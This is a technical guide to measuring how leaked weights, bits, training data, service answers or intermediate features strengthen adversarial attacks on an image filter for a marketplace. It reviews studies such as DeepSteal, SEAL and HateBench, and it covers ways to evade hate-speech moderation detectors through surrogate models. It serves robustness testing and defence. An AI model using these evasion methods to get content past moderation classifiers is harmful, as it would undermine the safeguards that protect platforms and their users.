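They also tested how much an attacker gains by knowing which route takes more work. Both attackers had the weights, so they differed only in this knowledge. In the traffic service, the attack without it multiplied the work by 412, and the attack with it by 983. The relative gain was smaller in a wildlife-monitoring service, from 1,915 to 2,029, because the detector already tended to choose the route that takes more work.

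The marketplace's filter runs a single network of fixed size, so this attack has little to exploit. If the engineers later add a detector that crops each item out of a crowded photo and classifies it separately, the tester should measure the number of calculations per upload, with and without the leaked architecture, alongside the attack success rate.

### Simulating a leak of some weights

Nobody has to steal anything to test a partial weight leak. The owner already holds every weight and can hand a chosen part to a test attacker:

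1. Choose what leaks, such as whole layers, a share of the weights in each layer, or the leading bits of every weight.
2. Copy that part of the target into a surrogate with the same architecture, and fill the rest with new starting values.
3. Fine-tune the surrogate on data the attacker could have, once with the copied weights fixed and once with them free to change.
4. Prepare adversarial examples on each surrogate and try them on the target.
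5. Repeat with different shares and different random values, then plot attack success against the share known.

The plot runs from an attacker who knows none of the weights and has only an architecture-matched surrogate to one who knows all of them, which makes the test white-box. The attacker needs to know the architecture first, because weights are of little use without knowing where they belong in the network. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) notes that almost all attacks that calculate a network's weights from its outputs also assume a known architecture, and argues that hiding the architecture would no longer be a promising protection if attackers could extract the weights without knowing it.

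For a fine-tuned model, the plot should show the share of private weights that have leaked, not the share of all weights. A ResNet-50 with two outputs has more than 23 million weights, but if the marketplace's engineers retrained only the final layer, just 4,098 are private (2,048 weights and a constant for each output). A seller who knew the base model would need only those 4,098 to have the whole filter, and would gain nothing from a leak of the other layers. The tester should therefore fill the unknown layers with the public model's weights if the attacker knows the base model, and with random values otherwise.

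The same reasoning applies to LoRA. The file of added weights may be tiny compared with the base model, but anyone who has both has the complete fine-tuned model.

### Leaking the leading bits

Some parts of a weight are more useful to an attacker than others. An attacker who knows only the signs of the toy filter's weights takes the same step as one who knows their values. Computers often store weights as signed 8-bit numbers, in which the first bit gives the sign, so for a model this simple the attacker needs only the first bit of each weight.

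In a deep network the sizes of the weights matter too, but one experiment suggests that knowing their leading bits still helps an attacker a lot. In *DeepSteal*, Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2021) recovered these bits using Rowhammer, a weakness in computer memory. Rapidly accessing one row of memory cells can disturb the cells beside it, and whether a cell flips depends on the bits stored around it. Attackers can therefore infer bits that belong to another program by watching for flips in their own part of the memory.

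Each recovered bit halves the range in which a weight can lie. If the first bit is 0, a signed 8-bit weight is between 0 and 127. If the second bit is 1, it is between 64 and 127. The researchers started each partly known weight near the middle of its range and trained the surrogate with an added penalty:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda \sum_{l} \left\lVert W^{l} - W^{l}_{\text{mean}} \right\rVert$$

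Here $L$ is the ordinary training loss, $W^{l}$ is the surrogate's weights in layer $l$, $W^{l}_{\text{mean}}$ contains the midpoints of their possible ranges, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If training pushed a weight outside its range, the algorithm moved it back. Fully known weights stayed fixed, and entirely unknown ones were trained without the penalty. A short round of ordinary fine-tuning followed.

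The attacker also had 4,096 labelled images, about 8% of the CIFAR-10 training set, but could not see any of the target's outputs. The table gives the targets' accuracy under PGD with a budget of about 8/255, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. Without an attack, accuracy was 93.16% for ResNet-18 and 89.96% for VGG-11.

| What the attacker had besides the images | Time to collect the bits | ResNet-18 | VGG-11 |
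|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture only | None | 62.58% | 62.08% |
| First bits, 1,500 rounds of measurement | 3.9 days | 54.80% | 58.27% |
| First bits, 3,000 rounds | 7.8 days | 12.49% | 37.60% |
| First bits, 4,000 rounds | 10.4 days | 2.21% | 26.44% |
| All usable bits, 4,000 rounds | 17.3 days | 1.89% | 17.20% |
| Every weight | Not applicable | 0.00% | 4.63% |

After 4,000 rounds, the attacker knew about 90% of ResNet-18's first bits, or 11.5% of all its bits, and did almost as much damage as someone with the whole model. ResNet-18's accuracy fell by about 8 points over the first 1,500 rounds and by another 42 over the next 1,500, so a tester who simulated only a small leak could easily conclude that this kind of leak hardly matters.

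The 60-point gain on ResNet-18 is partly due to a weak control, though. With so few images, the architecture-only surrogate reached an accuracy of just 72.68%. Rakin and colleagues also list an attack from a surrogate with a different architecture, Inception-V1, which was probably trained on more data. That attack reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 20.47%. In the same comparison, the attack with leaked bits reduced it to 1.2%, so the leak would lower accuracy by only about 19 more points for an attacker who could get a good surrogate elsewhere. The leak also helped less on traffic signs, where the images were larger. It lowered accuracy under attack from 68.28% to 43.5%, compared with 4.32% for a white-box attack.

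The route would be hard to use against the marketplace. The researchers tested it on a model running on an older desktop processor with DDR3 memory, not on a GPU. The attacker's program had to run on the same machine and collect bits for days while the same model stayed in service.

### Leaking the least important weights

Some owners may deliberately leave weights exposed because encrypting everything that passes between a chip and its memory slows a model down. *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (Zuo, Hua and colleagues, 2020) proposes a system, SEAL, that encrypts only the most important weights. SEAL ranks groups of weights within a layer by the sum of their absolute values and leaves the lowest-ranked groups readable. It encrypts the first two convolutional layers, the last convolutional layer and the final layer in full.

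To test how much the readable weights would help, the researchers simulated an attacker who copied them into a surrogate, set the unknown weights to random values and fine-tuned only those. The attacker had 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, generated another 40,000 from them and used the target's outputs as labels. The researchers then made 1,000 targeted adversarial examples on each surrogate, all of which fooled that surrogate.

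In tests of SEAL, which encrypts some of a model's weights, an attacker who knew the architecture but no weights succeeded against the target about 20% of the time. Being able to read up to half the weights gave the attacker no advantage, but the success rate rose quickly when SEAL encrypted less than 40% of the weights. The pattern was the same for VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, and the researchers chose to encrypt half the weights.

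Half of the weights did not help the attacker in SEAL, while about a ninth of the bits helped a great deal in *DeepSteal*, most likely because of which parts leaked. The readable weights in SEAL were the smallest ones, from the middle of the network, whereas the attacker in *DeepSteal* had leading bits that revealed something about nearly every weight in every layer. The SEAL result therefore does not mean that any half of a model can leak harmlessly. A tester can check how much the choice of weights matters by simulating leaks of the smallest half, the largest half and a random half.

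The simulated attacker may also have been weaker than a real one because it held the leaked weights fixed. With half or more of the weights encrypted, some surrogates did worse than the one with no leaked weights. Zuo and colleagues suggest that holding unimportant weights fixed hindered the training of the rest. A real attacker could let those weights change or ignore them, which is why the procedure above trains the surrogate both ways.

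### From accuracy advantage to attack advantage

Rizomiliotis, Diou and colleagues (2022), in *Partially Oblivious Neural Network Inference*, considered a similar bargain for homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. It is slow, especially when both the input and the model are encrypted, so they proposed leaving some weights unencrypted. They measure the damage as the attacker's advantage:

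$$\mathrm{Adv}_A(M, L) = \mathrm{ACC}_L - \mathrm{ACC}_{\emptyset}$$

$M$ is the model and $L$ is the set of leaked weights. Attacker $A$ can build a copy of $M$ with accuracy $\mathrm{ACC}_L$ using those weights, or $\mathrm{ACC}_{\emptyset}$ without them. $M$ is $\lambda$-secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can get an advantage above $\lambda$.

They conclude that an owner could leak up to 80% of a CIFAR-10 model's weights with practically no effect on security, but their results better support a figure of 70%. Leaking all the weights gave the attacker an advantage of about 70 points. With 20% of the weights encrypted and the rest leaked, the average advantage was still up to 18.2 points if the owner chose the encrypted weights at random and 8.9 if the owner chose the largest. With 30% encrypted, it fell below 2 points either way. For a smaller network that classifies handwritten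 digits, the advantage was still 72 points with a random half of the weights encrypted.

Even the 70% figure depends on a very weak attacker. The definition covers every realistic attacker, but the experiments cover only attackers who have too little data to train anything and who replace each missing value with zero, an average or a random number. Hiding only the biases (the constants that a network adds to its sums) cut this attacker's advantage on CIFAR-10 from 70.5 to 47.9 points. Someone with a few hundred images could probably recover most of the lost advantage by fine-tuning.

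The definition is still a good starting point for a robustness test. Replacing the accuracy of the copy with attack success on the target turns it into the gain from leakage:

$$G(L) = \max_{a \in A_L} \mathrm{ASR}(a) - \max_{a \in A_{\emptyset}} \mathrm{ASR}(a)$$

ASR is the attack success rate. $A_L$ is the set of attacks the tester tried with the leaked weights, and $A_{\emptyset}$ is the set tried without them. As in the base-model test, the tester picks the best attack from each set using different images from those used to measure the gain. $A_L$ should include every attack in $A_{\emptyset}$, so that the gain can be negative only by chance.

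Replacing accuracy matters because a leak can barely change a surrogate's accuracy yet make attacks on the target much more effective. On *DeepSteal*'s traffic signs, the leaked bits raised the surrogate's accuracy from 98.67% to 99.57%, an advantage of less than one point by the definition of Rizomiliotis and colleagues. Using the same bits in the attack made the target misclassify another 25% of attacked images. Without the leak, the surrogate already classified the signs well but did not share the target's weaknesses.

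### Recovering weights from power use

The most thorough study of partial recovery, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), is also the most discouraging for an attacker. It examined whether someone could read all of a trained network's weights from the power its chip consumes. Earlier researchers had recovered some weights this way, usually from the first layers of small networks or from networks with random weights.

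The method comes from code-breaking. The attacker records a trace of the chip's power use as it processes each known input. For each possible value of a weight, the attacker calculates what the chip would compute and how much power that should take. The attacker picks the value whose predicted power use best matches the traces, uses it to work out the next weight, and continues layer by layer.

To find out how hard this is in the attacker's best case, the researchers simulated perfect measurements. In one version, each trace showed how many bits were set to 1 in each intermediate result. In the other, which worked better, each trace showed how many bits changed from one result to the next. The attacker also knew the exact architecture and did not have to recover the parameters of the normalisation layers.

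Even so, 150,000 traces were not enough to recover every weight of an 8-layer network exactly. The same kind of attack on AES, a standard cipher, needs fewer than ten traces. One reason is that the networks rounded values to 16-bit numbers, which are spaced about 0.008 apart between 8 and 16. If a running total is 8, adding 0.001 or 0.002 leaves it at 8, so two different weights can produce identical traces. Another reason is that the values inside a network become less varied in the deeper layers, so the attacker has fewer distinct cases to compare.

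#### An approximate copy is enough

An attacker doesn't need exact weights to fool the model, because many small errors in the weights vanish when the network rounds a sum or sets a negative value to zero. With 5,000 traces of the more informative kind, the copy of the 8-layer network matched the original's accuracy of 84.45%. Adversarial examples made on the copy worked as well against the original as a white-box attack, and better than those from an ordinary surrogate trained on CIFAR-10. The attacker needed 20,000 traces of the less informative kind.

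Deeper networks were much harder:

| Network | Layers to recover | Noise-free traces for a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 20,000 or 40,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | More than 200,000 |

Qaiss and colleagues state several times that 20,000 traces are enough for VGG-11, but the successful extraction they describe in most detail used 40,000. They may simply have chosen 40,000 for that experiment, but the lower figure needs more support. A convolutional network applies the same weights at many positions in an image, and both figures depend on an improved method that picks the position with the most varied inputs for each weight. When the researchers used one fixed position throughout, the extraction failed even with 40,000 traces.

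For ResNet-18, the extraction failed in the second-to-last layer. That one run took about 2,400 GPU-hours, which would have cost more than $5,000 to rent. Depth seems to matter more than the number of weights, since ResNet-18 has only slightly more weights than VGG-11.

#### Using the layers that were recovered

An attacker can tell where extraction failed because the best guess for each weight no longer stands out from the other guesses. The researchers tested how useful the layers recovered before that point are for an attack on all three networks. They kept the recovered layers, gave the remaining ones new random weights and fine-tuned this surrogate on CIFAR-10 until its accuracy was within 1.1 points of the target's. They then ran PGD for 75 steps with a budget of 5/255 and took the median success rate of three surrogates.

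Adversarial examples transferred better when the attacker had recovered more layers. With few layers recovered, the success rate fell towards that of an ordinary surrogate. The researchers show these results only in a chart, so exact figures for the gain per layer are unavailable. Matching the surrogates' accuracy makes the comparison more convincing, because a better-trained surrogate cannot explain the difference. The attacker also needed less training data when more layers had been recovered.

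However, the attacker had up to 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images for this, the full standard training set. A seller with 1,000 public photographs would start with a much worse surrogate. The leaked layers might help more, because they replace training the seller cannot do, or less, because the seller cannot train the remaining layers properly. The marketplace's tester would have to run the simulation with the smaller dataset to find out.

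#### What noise does

All of those results assume perfect measurements. At the lowest noise level for which the researchers give a figure, the 8-layer network took about 200,000 traces instead of 5,000. With four times as much noise, 800,000 traces were not enough.

The researchers estimated real noise by adjusting their simulation until it reproduced the results of an earlier physical attack on an edge GPU. The matching noise level was more than 200 times the smallest one. They then tried to extract a trained EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier, with 12.24 million traces. Bitwise accuracy, the share of weights recovered exactly, was 33.9% in the first layer (about 293 of 864 weights) and 1.74% in the second (about 5 of 288).

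The earlier attack had looked much more successful. When the researchers reproduced its conditions at the same noise level, they recovered 85.76% of the first layer and 76.39% of the second. But that network had random weights, and the attacker received the correct values of all the earlier weights before guessing each new one. A tester who simulates a leak should use a trained model and let the attacker's mistakes carry over, or recovering the weights will look much easier than it is.

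### Which partial leaks are plausible

The evidence supports testing some of these leaks routinely and treating others as hypothetical.

| Leak | What it would take | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A public document, or readings from a shared GPU | Test routinely |
| The retrained layers or a LoRA file | One misplaced file, if the base model is public | Test as white-box |
| Weights that the owner leaves unencrypted | Nothing, because the design exposes them | Test with exactly those weights |
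| Leading bits, through memory faults | Days on the same machine, with a model in vulnerable memory | Test if the hardware matches; otherwise label it hypothetical |
| The first few layers, through power use | Physical access and far cleaner measurements than today's | Laboratory assumption |
| A whole modern network, through power use | New methods | Laboratory assumption |

The third row includes services that split a model between protected and ordinary hardware, where the owner knows in advance which layers an attacker could read.

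The marketplace rents its GPUs in a data centre, so a seller cannot attach measuring equipment to them. A company that ships its model inside a camera or a car has more reason to worry about attacks that measure power use. Even then, the attack recovers the early layers first, and in a fine-tuned model those may be identical to the early layers of the public model.

Knowledge of the base model could also make the attack easier. An attacker who already has the early layers can calculate the exact inputs to the first private layer and start there, so no errors carry over from earlier layers. Qaiss and colleagues did not test this case. The reduced variety of values in deep layers would still be an obstacle, but the attacker may need fewer traces when only the last layers are private than when the whole network is.

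## Testing when data, outputs or intermediate features have leaked

An attacker without a model's weights can still approximate its decision boundaries by training a surrogate on the same data. Training places a classifier's boundaries where they separate its training examples, so two models trained on the same photographs tend to have similar boundaries. Fenaux and Kerschbaum's comparison of published attacks suggests that an attacker with both the training data and the training procedure can do nearly as well as one with the parameters.

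A surrogate also learns the quirks of its training data. If the filter had learned from the private photographs to treat a wooden table as a sign of a banned knife, a surrogate trained on those photographs would probably share this weakness, while one trained on public photographs of knives probably would not.

The right test depends on what leaked. In each row below, the surrogate and its control should have the same architecture, starting weights and training settings, and the tester should use the same attack on both.

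| What leaked | Surrogate | Control | Quantity to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact training set | Trained on the leaked training photographs | Trained on as many private photographs that the filter never saw | Number of photographs |
| Other data from the same distribution | Trained on private photographs that the filter never saw | Trained on as many public photographs of goods | Number of photographs |
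| The service's answers | Trained on photographs with the filter's labels or scores | Trained on the same photographs with their true labels | Number of answers |
| Features passed between machines | Trained to match the features as well as the answers | Trained on the same photographs and answers, without the features | Layer observed |

### Subtracting what public data already provides

Suppose a seller has 1,000 public photographs and obtains 200 private ones. The tester trains a surrogate on all 1,200, and its adversarial examples fool the filter 55% of the time. A control surrogate trained on 1,200 public photographs of the same kind reaches 50%. The leak therefore adds only 5 percentage points, because the seller could have reached 50% without it.

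A control trained on only the original 1,000 public photographs would show the seller's total gain from the leaked photographs. If it reached 48%, that gain would be 7 points, with 2 from having more photographs and 5 from having the marketplace's own. The total matters if sellers cannot easily find another 200 suitable pictures. Differences this small can arise by chance, so the tester should train several surrogates of each kind from different random starting values.

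### The training set and data like it

The exact training set may be more useful to an attacker than similar data, because the model has fitted those examples, including any with wrong labels. The marketplace can measure the difference only if its engineers keep some private photographs out of training. If surrogates trained on each set do equally well, the unused photographs need as much protection as the training set.

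An attacker may not need the exact training examples, since attacks can transfer between networks trained on separate halves of a dataset. An attacker whose collection mixes training images with others can also try to work out which ones the model was trained on, and adversarial training may make this easier.

*Investigation of the impact effectiveness of adversarial data leakage attacks* (2024), from Orenburg State University, examines how attacks based on leaked data affect cloud-deployed intrusion detectors, which look for suspicious network traffic. It uses two datasets of traffic from internet-connected devices, IoTID20 and CIC-IoT-2023. It concludes that the attacks do affect cloud services and that defenders must keep updating their methods. The abstract gives no success rates and no comparison with an attacker who lacked the leaked data, so it doesn't show how much the leak helps.

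Both datasets are public, so to measure the gain, a tester would have to choose which records to treat as private. The tester could train the detector on half of CIC-IoT-2023, then train one surrogate on records from that half and another on the same number of records from the other half. A third surrogate could use IoTID20, after the tester reduces both datasets to the measurements they share. The perturbation budget also needs more care than for images, because an altered record must still describe traffic that a device could send and that would do the intended harm.

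### A service's answers

An attacker who has unlabelled data can ask the service to label it. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated an earlier study of hate-speech detectors that included this attack. They trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, as surrogates to imitate Google's Perspective, OpenAI's omni-Moderation and the open model TweetHate. The surrogates agreed with the detectors they imitated on 92% to 95% of test texts.

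The researchers then took 120 hateful texts that all three detectors had flagged and altered them with TextFooler, which replaces words until a classifier changes its answer. They ran it directly against each detector and, separately, against each surrogate. In the surrogate runs, they submitted only the finished text to the detector.

| Detector | Direct attack | Queries per text, direct attack | RoBERTa surrogate fooled | Detector fooled using RoBERTa | BERT surrogate fooled | Detector fooled using BERT |
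|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 88.3% | 307 | 92.5% | 43.3% | 92.5% | 34.2% |
| omni-Moderation | 91.7% | 218 | 90.0% | 29.7% | 90.8% | 24.6% |
| TweetHate | 99.1% | 207 | 91.2% | 52.1% | 96.4% | 21.0% |

These figures come from a fresh random sample of texts. The original study's sample was too easy, since OpenAI's older detector missed 6 of the 120 texts even when they were unaltered. Becker and colleagues also tested the original sample and a third one from newer language models. Across all three samples, the attacks fooled the surrogates 89% to 100% of the time but the detectors only 17% to 64% of the time. Direct attacks on the detectors succeeded 88% to 99% of the time.

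Even the direct rates probably overstate the harm. When the researchers checked ten TextFooler texts for each detector by hand, only seven to nine were as hateful as the originals. In others, the attack had changed the word for the targeted group, so the detector may have been right to let the text through. A test on text therefore needs a person to check the meaning, because no simple limit, like 8/255 for pixel changes in images, guarantees that the meaning stays the same.

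The surrogate attack needs only one query per text, but labeling the largest training set for the surrogate took another 7,282. Direct attacks on 33 texts would take about as many queries against omni-Moderation. On the marketplace, getting that many labels would require 146 accounts with 50 uploads each. When Becker and colleagues used smaller training sets, down to 100 texts, attacks on the detectors generally became less successful.

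The study does not show how much the detectors' answers helped the attacks, because it did not include a comparison surrogate trained on the same texts with their correct labels. The surrogates matched the correct labels 79% to 86% of the time and matched the detectors' answers more often. They had evidently learned some of the detectors' mistakes, but without that comparison the study cannot establish whether this made the attacks more successful.

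### Success on the surrogate and on the target

A high success rate on the surrogate mainly shows that the search worked, because the attack chooses its changes by checking them against the surrogate. TextFooler stops as soon as the surrogate gives the wrong answer. The target's decision boundary may lie slightly further away or in a different direction, so the same changes may not make the target fail.

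An attack that stops as soon as it fools a surrogate can fail against the real model. The toy filter scores an item as $3x_1 - 2x_2 - 0.8$. Suppose a surrogate scores it as $2.5x_1 - x_2 - 1$. Both give the banned item at (0.60, 0.40) a positive score, so both reject it. Moving each number by 0.03, to (0.57, 0.43), lowers the surrogate's score to −0.005, so the attack stops there. The filter's score is still 0.05, so it catches the item. Moving each number by 0.05, to (0.55, 0.45), lowers the score to −0.075 on the surrogate and −0.05 on the filter, and the item gets past both.

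Becker and colleagues' attack stopped at the surrogate's decision boundary, so a more persistent attacker might have fooled the detectors more often. A tester should therefore let the attack continue until it has used the whole perturbation budget, although further changes to a text are more likely to alter its meaning.

A surrogate's agreement with the target on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to whether its attacks will transfer, because most ordinary inputs lie far from either model's decision boundary. BERT agreed with Perspective slightly more often than RoBERTa did (95.1% against 94.6%), but attacks built on BERT fooled Perspective less often. A better search on the surrogate may not help either. Becker and colleagues conclude that using the surrogate's gradients makes the attack slightly stronger, but on the fresh sample the success rate against the detector rose for two of the six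 pairs of surrogate and detector, stayed the same for one and fell for three.

The success rate on the surrogate is still worth recording alongside the rate on the target. A low rate on the surrogate suggests that the attack itself failed and that the tester needs a better one before drawing conclusions about the leak.

### Features intercepted between machines

Some services split a neural network between two machines. A phone or camera runs the early layers and sends their output, called intermediate features or activations, to a server that runs the rest. *Exploiting Edge Features for Transferable Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Machine Learning* examines what an attacker can do with those features without the model weights on either machine. Rossolini, Brau and colleagues released it as a preprint in July 2025 and published a longer version in a journal that October.

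The attacker might be an ordinary user whose own device handles the features, or someone who obtained the encryption key through a side channel. The features arrive as a flat list of numbers, but neighbouring positions in an image tend to have related values, which leaves a regular pattern that reveals the width of the original grid. With 512 lists, the researchers' estimate was correct for every model and layer they tried. A tester who owns the model can skip this step and give the surrogate's designer the correct dimensions.

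The surrogate then learns to reproduce both the features and the final answer by minimising:

$$L = \alpha \left\lVert f_e(x) - g_e(x) \right\rVert_2^2 + \beta L_{\text{out}}(g, f, x)$$

Here $f$ is the target and $g$ is the surrogate. Their early layers compute the features $f_e(x)$ and $g_e(x)$ for image $x$. $L_{\text{out}}$ measures the error in the surrogate's final answer. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the two aims, and equal weights gave the best results overall. A few extra trainable layers convert the surrogate's features to the same dimensions as the target's.

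The baseline was the same VGG-16 surrogate trained without the features. Both versions used the same 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, which the targets had not trained on. With a budget of 8/255, PGD attacks prepared on the baseline fooled the target 61% of the time, compared with 96% when the surrogate had also learned from the features. Since both attackers had the same images, the 35-point gain comes from the features.

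#### Features compared with answers

A further experiment separated how much the features help the attacker from how much the service's answers do. It used GFCS, an attack that combines a surrogate with up to 100 queries per image, against a ResNet-56 with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0.

| Answers used to train the surrogate | Success without features | Success with features |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, none from the service | 67.4% | 95.7% |
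| The service's labels | 66.3% | 93.5% |
| The service's scores | 69.6% | 96.7% |

The features added 27 to 28 percentage points in every row. Replacing the true labels with the service's scores added only about 2 points without the features and 1 with them. The rates are all multiples of 1/92, which suggests that the researchers tested 92 images and that the 2-point difference comes from two of them.

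The hate-speech study lacked this control, and the result here suggests that much of a surrogate's success can come from the data rather than the target's answers. But GFCS also queries the target during the attack, so even the attacker who trained on true labels received some answers. A pure transfer attack might benefit more from training on the target's answers.

The features also let attacks succeed with fewer queries and smaller changes. With a limit of 25 queries and no limit on the size of the change, GFCS fooled the ResNet-56 86% of the time without the features and 98% with them. Successful attacks needed an average of 6.5 queries instead of 17.5, and the average change was little more than half as large. A tester should therefore record queries and the size of the change alongside the success rate, especially for a service with a low upload cap.

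The preprint suggests that its largest gain from features, 51% against ResNet-56, came from similarities between the surrogate's and target's architectures. This similarity is unlikely to be the main reason, because the surrogate was a VGG-16 both with and without the features. The journal version omits this explanation.

#### Which layer leaked

Rossolini and colleagues also varied where they split the network. The table shows PGD success rates on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, with a budget of 8/255. They split the surrogate and target at the same block, and the baseline learned only from the target's scores.

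| Target | No features | Features after block 1 | After block 2 | After block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62% | 73% | 79% | 74% |
| VGG-16 | 69% | 86% | 90% | 94% |
| MobileNetV2 | 74% | 73% | 85% | 88% |

Features from later layers were usually more useful to the attacker, although ResNet-50 was most vulnerable when the leaked features came from after the second block. Features from MobileNetV2's first block gave the attacker no advantage. Testing a single layer could therefore give a badly wrong estimate of the effect of a leak elsewhere in the network.

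The attacker may not know how deep the split is. When the researchers matched features from a deep layer of the target to a very shallow layer of the surrogate, attacks did worse than with no features at all. To avoid this, the attacker can train several surrogates on the same intercepted features, each split at a different depth, and choose the one most accurate on ordinary images. In these tests, that surrogate also tended to produce the most transferable attacks. The tester should give the simulated attacker the same choice, since a poorly chosen split would make the leak look harmless.

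If the marketplace moved the filter's early layers onto sellers' phones, any seller could read the features those layers produce. Because its engineers retrained only the last layers, a seller who has read the licence notice can already compute those features with the public ResNet-50 and would gain nothing by intercepting them. If the engineers retrained every layer, the features would reveal something new. The control should then be a surrogate built from the public ResNet-50 without the intercepted features. Rossolini and colleagues trained their surrogates from random weights and left pre-trained ones to future work, so an attacker who already knows the base model could gain much less than they measured.

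## Running the tests and reading the results

The marketplace's tester has a list of leaks from the audit and a set of surrogates for each leak. The tester still has to run the attacks against the filter through the same route sellers use, and decide how far to trust the differences in their success rates.

### The order of the tests

A full test runs in this order:

1. Choose the inputs. The marketplace's tester takes photographs of prohibited goods that the filter catches before any alteration, and keeps a separate group for choosing and tuning attacks.
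2. Fix the aim and the budgets. Here the aim is a verdict of "permitted". The budgets cover the size of the change, the number of uploads and accounts, and the computing time.
3. Run the no-leak baseline with the strongest attacks available to an outsider.
4. Run one test for each leak that the audit found plausible.
5. Test the combinations of leaks that one attacker could plausibly hold.
6. Run a white-box test with attacks adapted to the service's defences.

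The usual formula for untargeted success, which Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) give in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, leaves out inputs that the model already gets wrong:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[C(x_i) = y_i \ \text{and}\ C(x_i^{\text{adv}}) \neq y_i\right]$$

Here $C$ is the classifier, $x_i$ is one of $N$ inputs, $x_i^{\text{adv}}$ is the altered version of that input, and $y_i$ is the correct label. The bracket equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise, and $M$ is the number of inputs the classifier labels correctly before the attack. The marketplace's tester uses only photographs that the filter already catches, so $M$ equals $N$ at every knowledge level.

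Tests need more than one perturbation budget. Dong and colleagues ran 15 attacks on 16 image classifiers and found that the ranking of two defences could reverse when the budget or number of steps changed. They recommend plotting attack success against the budget, and also against the number of steps or queries. The marketplace's tester could use budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, and record how many uploads each successful attack took.

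Five leaks can combine in 26 ways, but few of those combinations would be available to any one person. The marketplace's twelve business partners see scores and can read the public licence notice, so those two leaks need to be tested together. The combined gain may be much larger than the sum of the two separate gains, because a partner who learns the base model from the notice could use the scores to solve for the filter's private last layer.

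### The no-leak baseline

Without a leak, an outsider can still use query attacks, transfer attacks or both. If the service returns scores, a query attack can try random changes and keep those that move the score the way the attacker wants, without estimating the gradient. SimBA adds or subtracts a randomly chosen direction from the image, while Square Attack changes square patches at random places. Ilyas and colleagues describe a Clarifai detector of explicit images that returns one probability for a yes-or-no question, much like the marketplace's partner interface.

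An attacker who sees only labels can start with a large change and shrink it. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts with an image that the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original while the answer stays wrong. Suppose the toy filter rejects the banned item at (0.60, 0.40), and the seller also has a permitted item at (0.40, 0.60). The seller uploads the point halfway between them, (0.50, 0.50), and the filter permits it. The seller then halves the remaining distance to the banned item twice. The filter permits the first point, (0.55, 0.45), but rejects the second, (0.575, 0.425). After three uploads, the seller knows that changing each value by 0.05 is enough and changing each by 0.025 is not. With photographs, the straight line between two images seldom leads to the nearest part of the boundary, so the attack also has to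 search sideways, which takes many more queries.

#### Choosing a strong enough baseline

Suya, Suri and colleagues, in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (a different survey from Fenaux and Kerschbaum's), sorted 164 attacks published up to 2023 by what the attacker has. They used four questions:

- Can the attacker query the model before the final attempt?
- Does the service return a label, a few top scores or all the scores?
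- How much do the attacker's data overlap with the kind of data the model trained on?
- Does the attacker have enough data to train a useful model?

An outsider attacking the marketplace's model sees the labels it returns and has photographs that partly resemble the private ones. Suya and colleagues found no published attack designed for an attacker with this knowledge. They found only one designed for services that return a few top scores, although such services are common. There may be no standard attack for a given level of knowledge, so a tester has to adapt attacks from similar settings and keep the best.

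More information does not always produce a better attack. In targeted tests with a limit of 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded about 20% of the time, while attacks using all the scores succeeded almost every time. But when Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to use only the top score, it did worse than a label-only attack at most query limits. An attacker who sees the top score can ignore it and use the label, so the baseline for that setting should be whichever attack does better.

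They also corrected an unfair comparison in earlier work. An attack called ODS-RGF, which uses four surrogate models, needed an average of 1,242 queries per image, against 2,317 for Square Attack, which uses none. The researchers then used the same surrogates to prepare a transfer attack, and ran Square Attack only on the images where that attack failed. This simple combination lowered the average to 117 queries, with a success rate of 100% compared with 97.7% for ODS-RGF.

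In the marketplace's baseline, the simulated seller should likewise first upload a photograph prepared on public models, then use any remaining uploads to improve it. If the tester gave surrogates only to the better-informed attacker, they would attribute to the leak gains that any attacker could have made without it.

The filter's defences should be on during the baseline test. According to *RobustBlack* (2024), even old defences can stop black-box attacks that work very well against undefended models, so published success rates for undefended models are a poor substitute for testing the filter itself.

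### Sending photographs the way a client would

A real seller uploads an image file, which the marketplace decodes and resizes before passing it to the filter. The code for several well-known query attacks changes the image after those steps, as Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2025) point out in *Do Not Overestimate Black-box Attacks*. A test that uses such code gives the simulated attacker the model's input size, which a client would not know, and far fewer pixel values to search. A photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has more than three million values, about 21 times as many as the 224-by-224 version that a typical model receives.

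The shortcut also means that the attacker's changes don't go through JPEG compression, which discards some fine detail. It can produce values that no image file can hold, such as a negative brightness, and the code for the Bandits Attack does not remove these values.

Wu and colleagues tested SimBA, Square Attack and the Bandits Attack on 1,000 ImageNet images, with changes limited to 0.05 of the pixel range and at most 1,000 queries per image. They ran each attack directly on a local model and then through a cloud interface, where the altered images were encoded and resized. Square Attack and the Bandits Attack succeeded less often through the interface, though their exact rates appear only in charts. SimBA succeeded only about 5% of the time either way, and most of its attempts used all 1,000 queries. The interface seems to have been DeepAPI, the researchers' own open-source service built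 on public models, so the drop probably comes from the image handling rather than any company's defences.

Queries also take time and money. Wu and colleagues put the price of a commercial service at about $1 per 1,000 requests and its response time at 0.5 to 2 seconds. At that speed, sending 1,000 queries one after another takes between 8 and 33 minutes per photograph. An attacker can shorten the wait by sending queries in parallel.

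#### Preprocessing is something an attacker can learn

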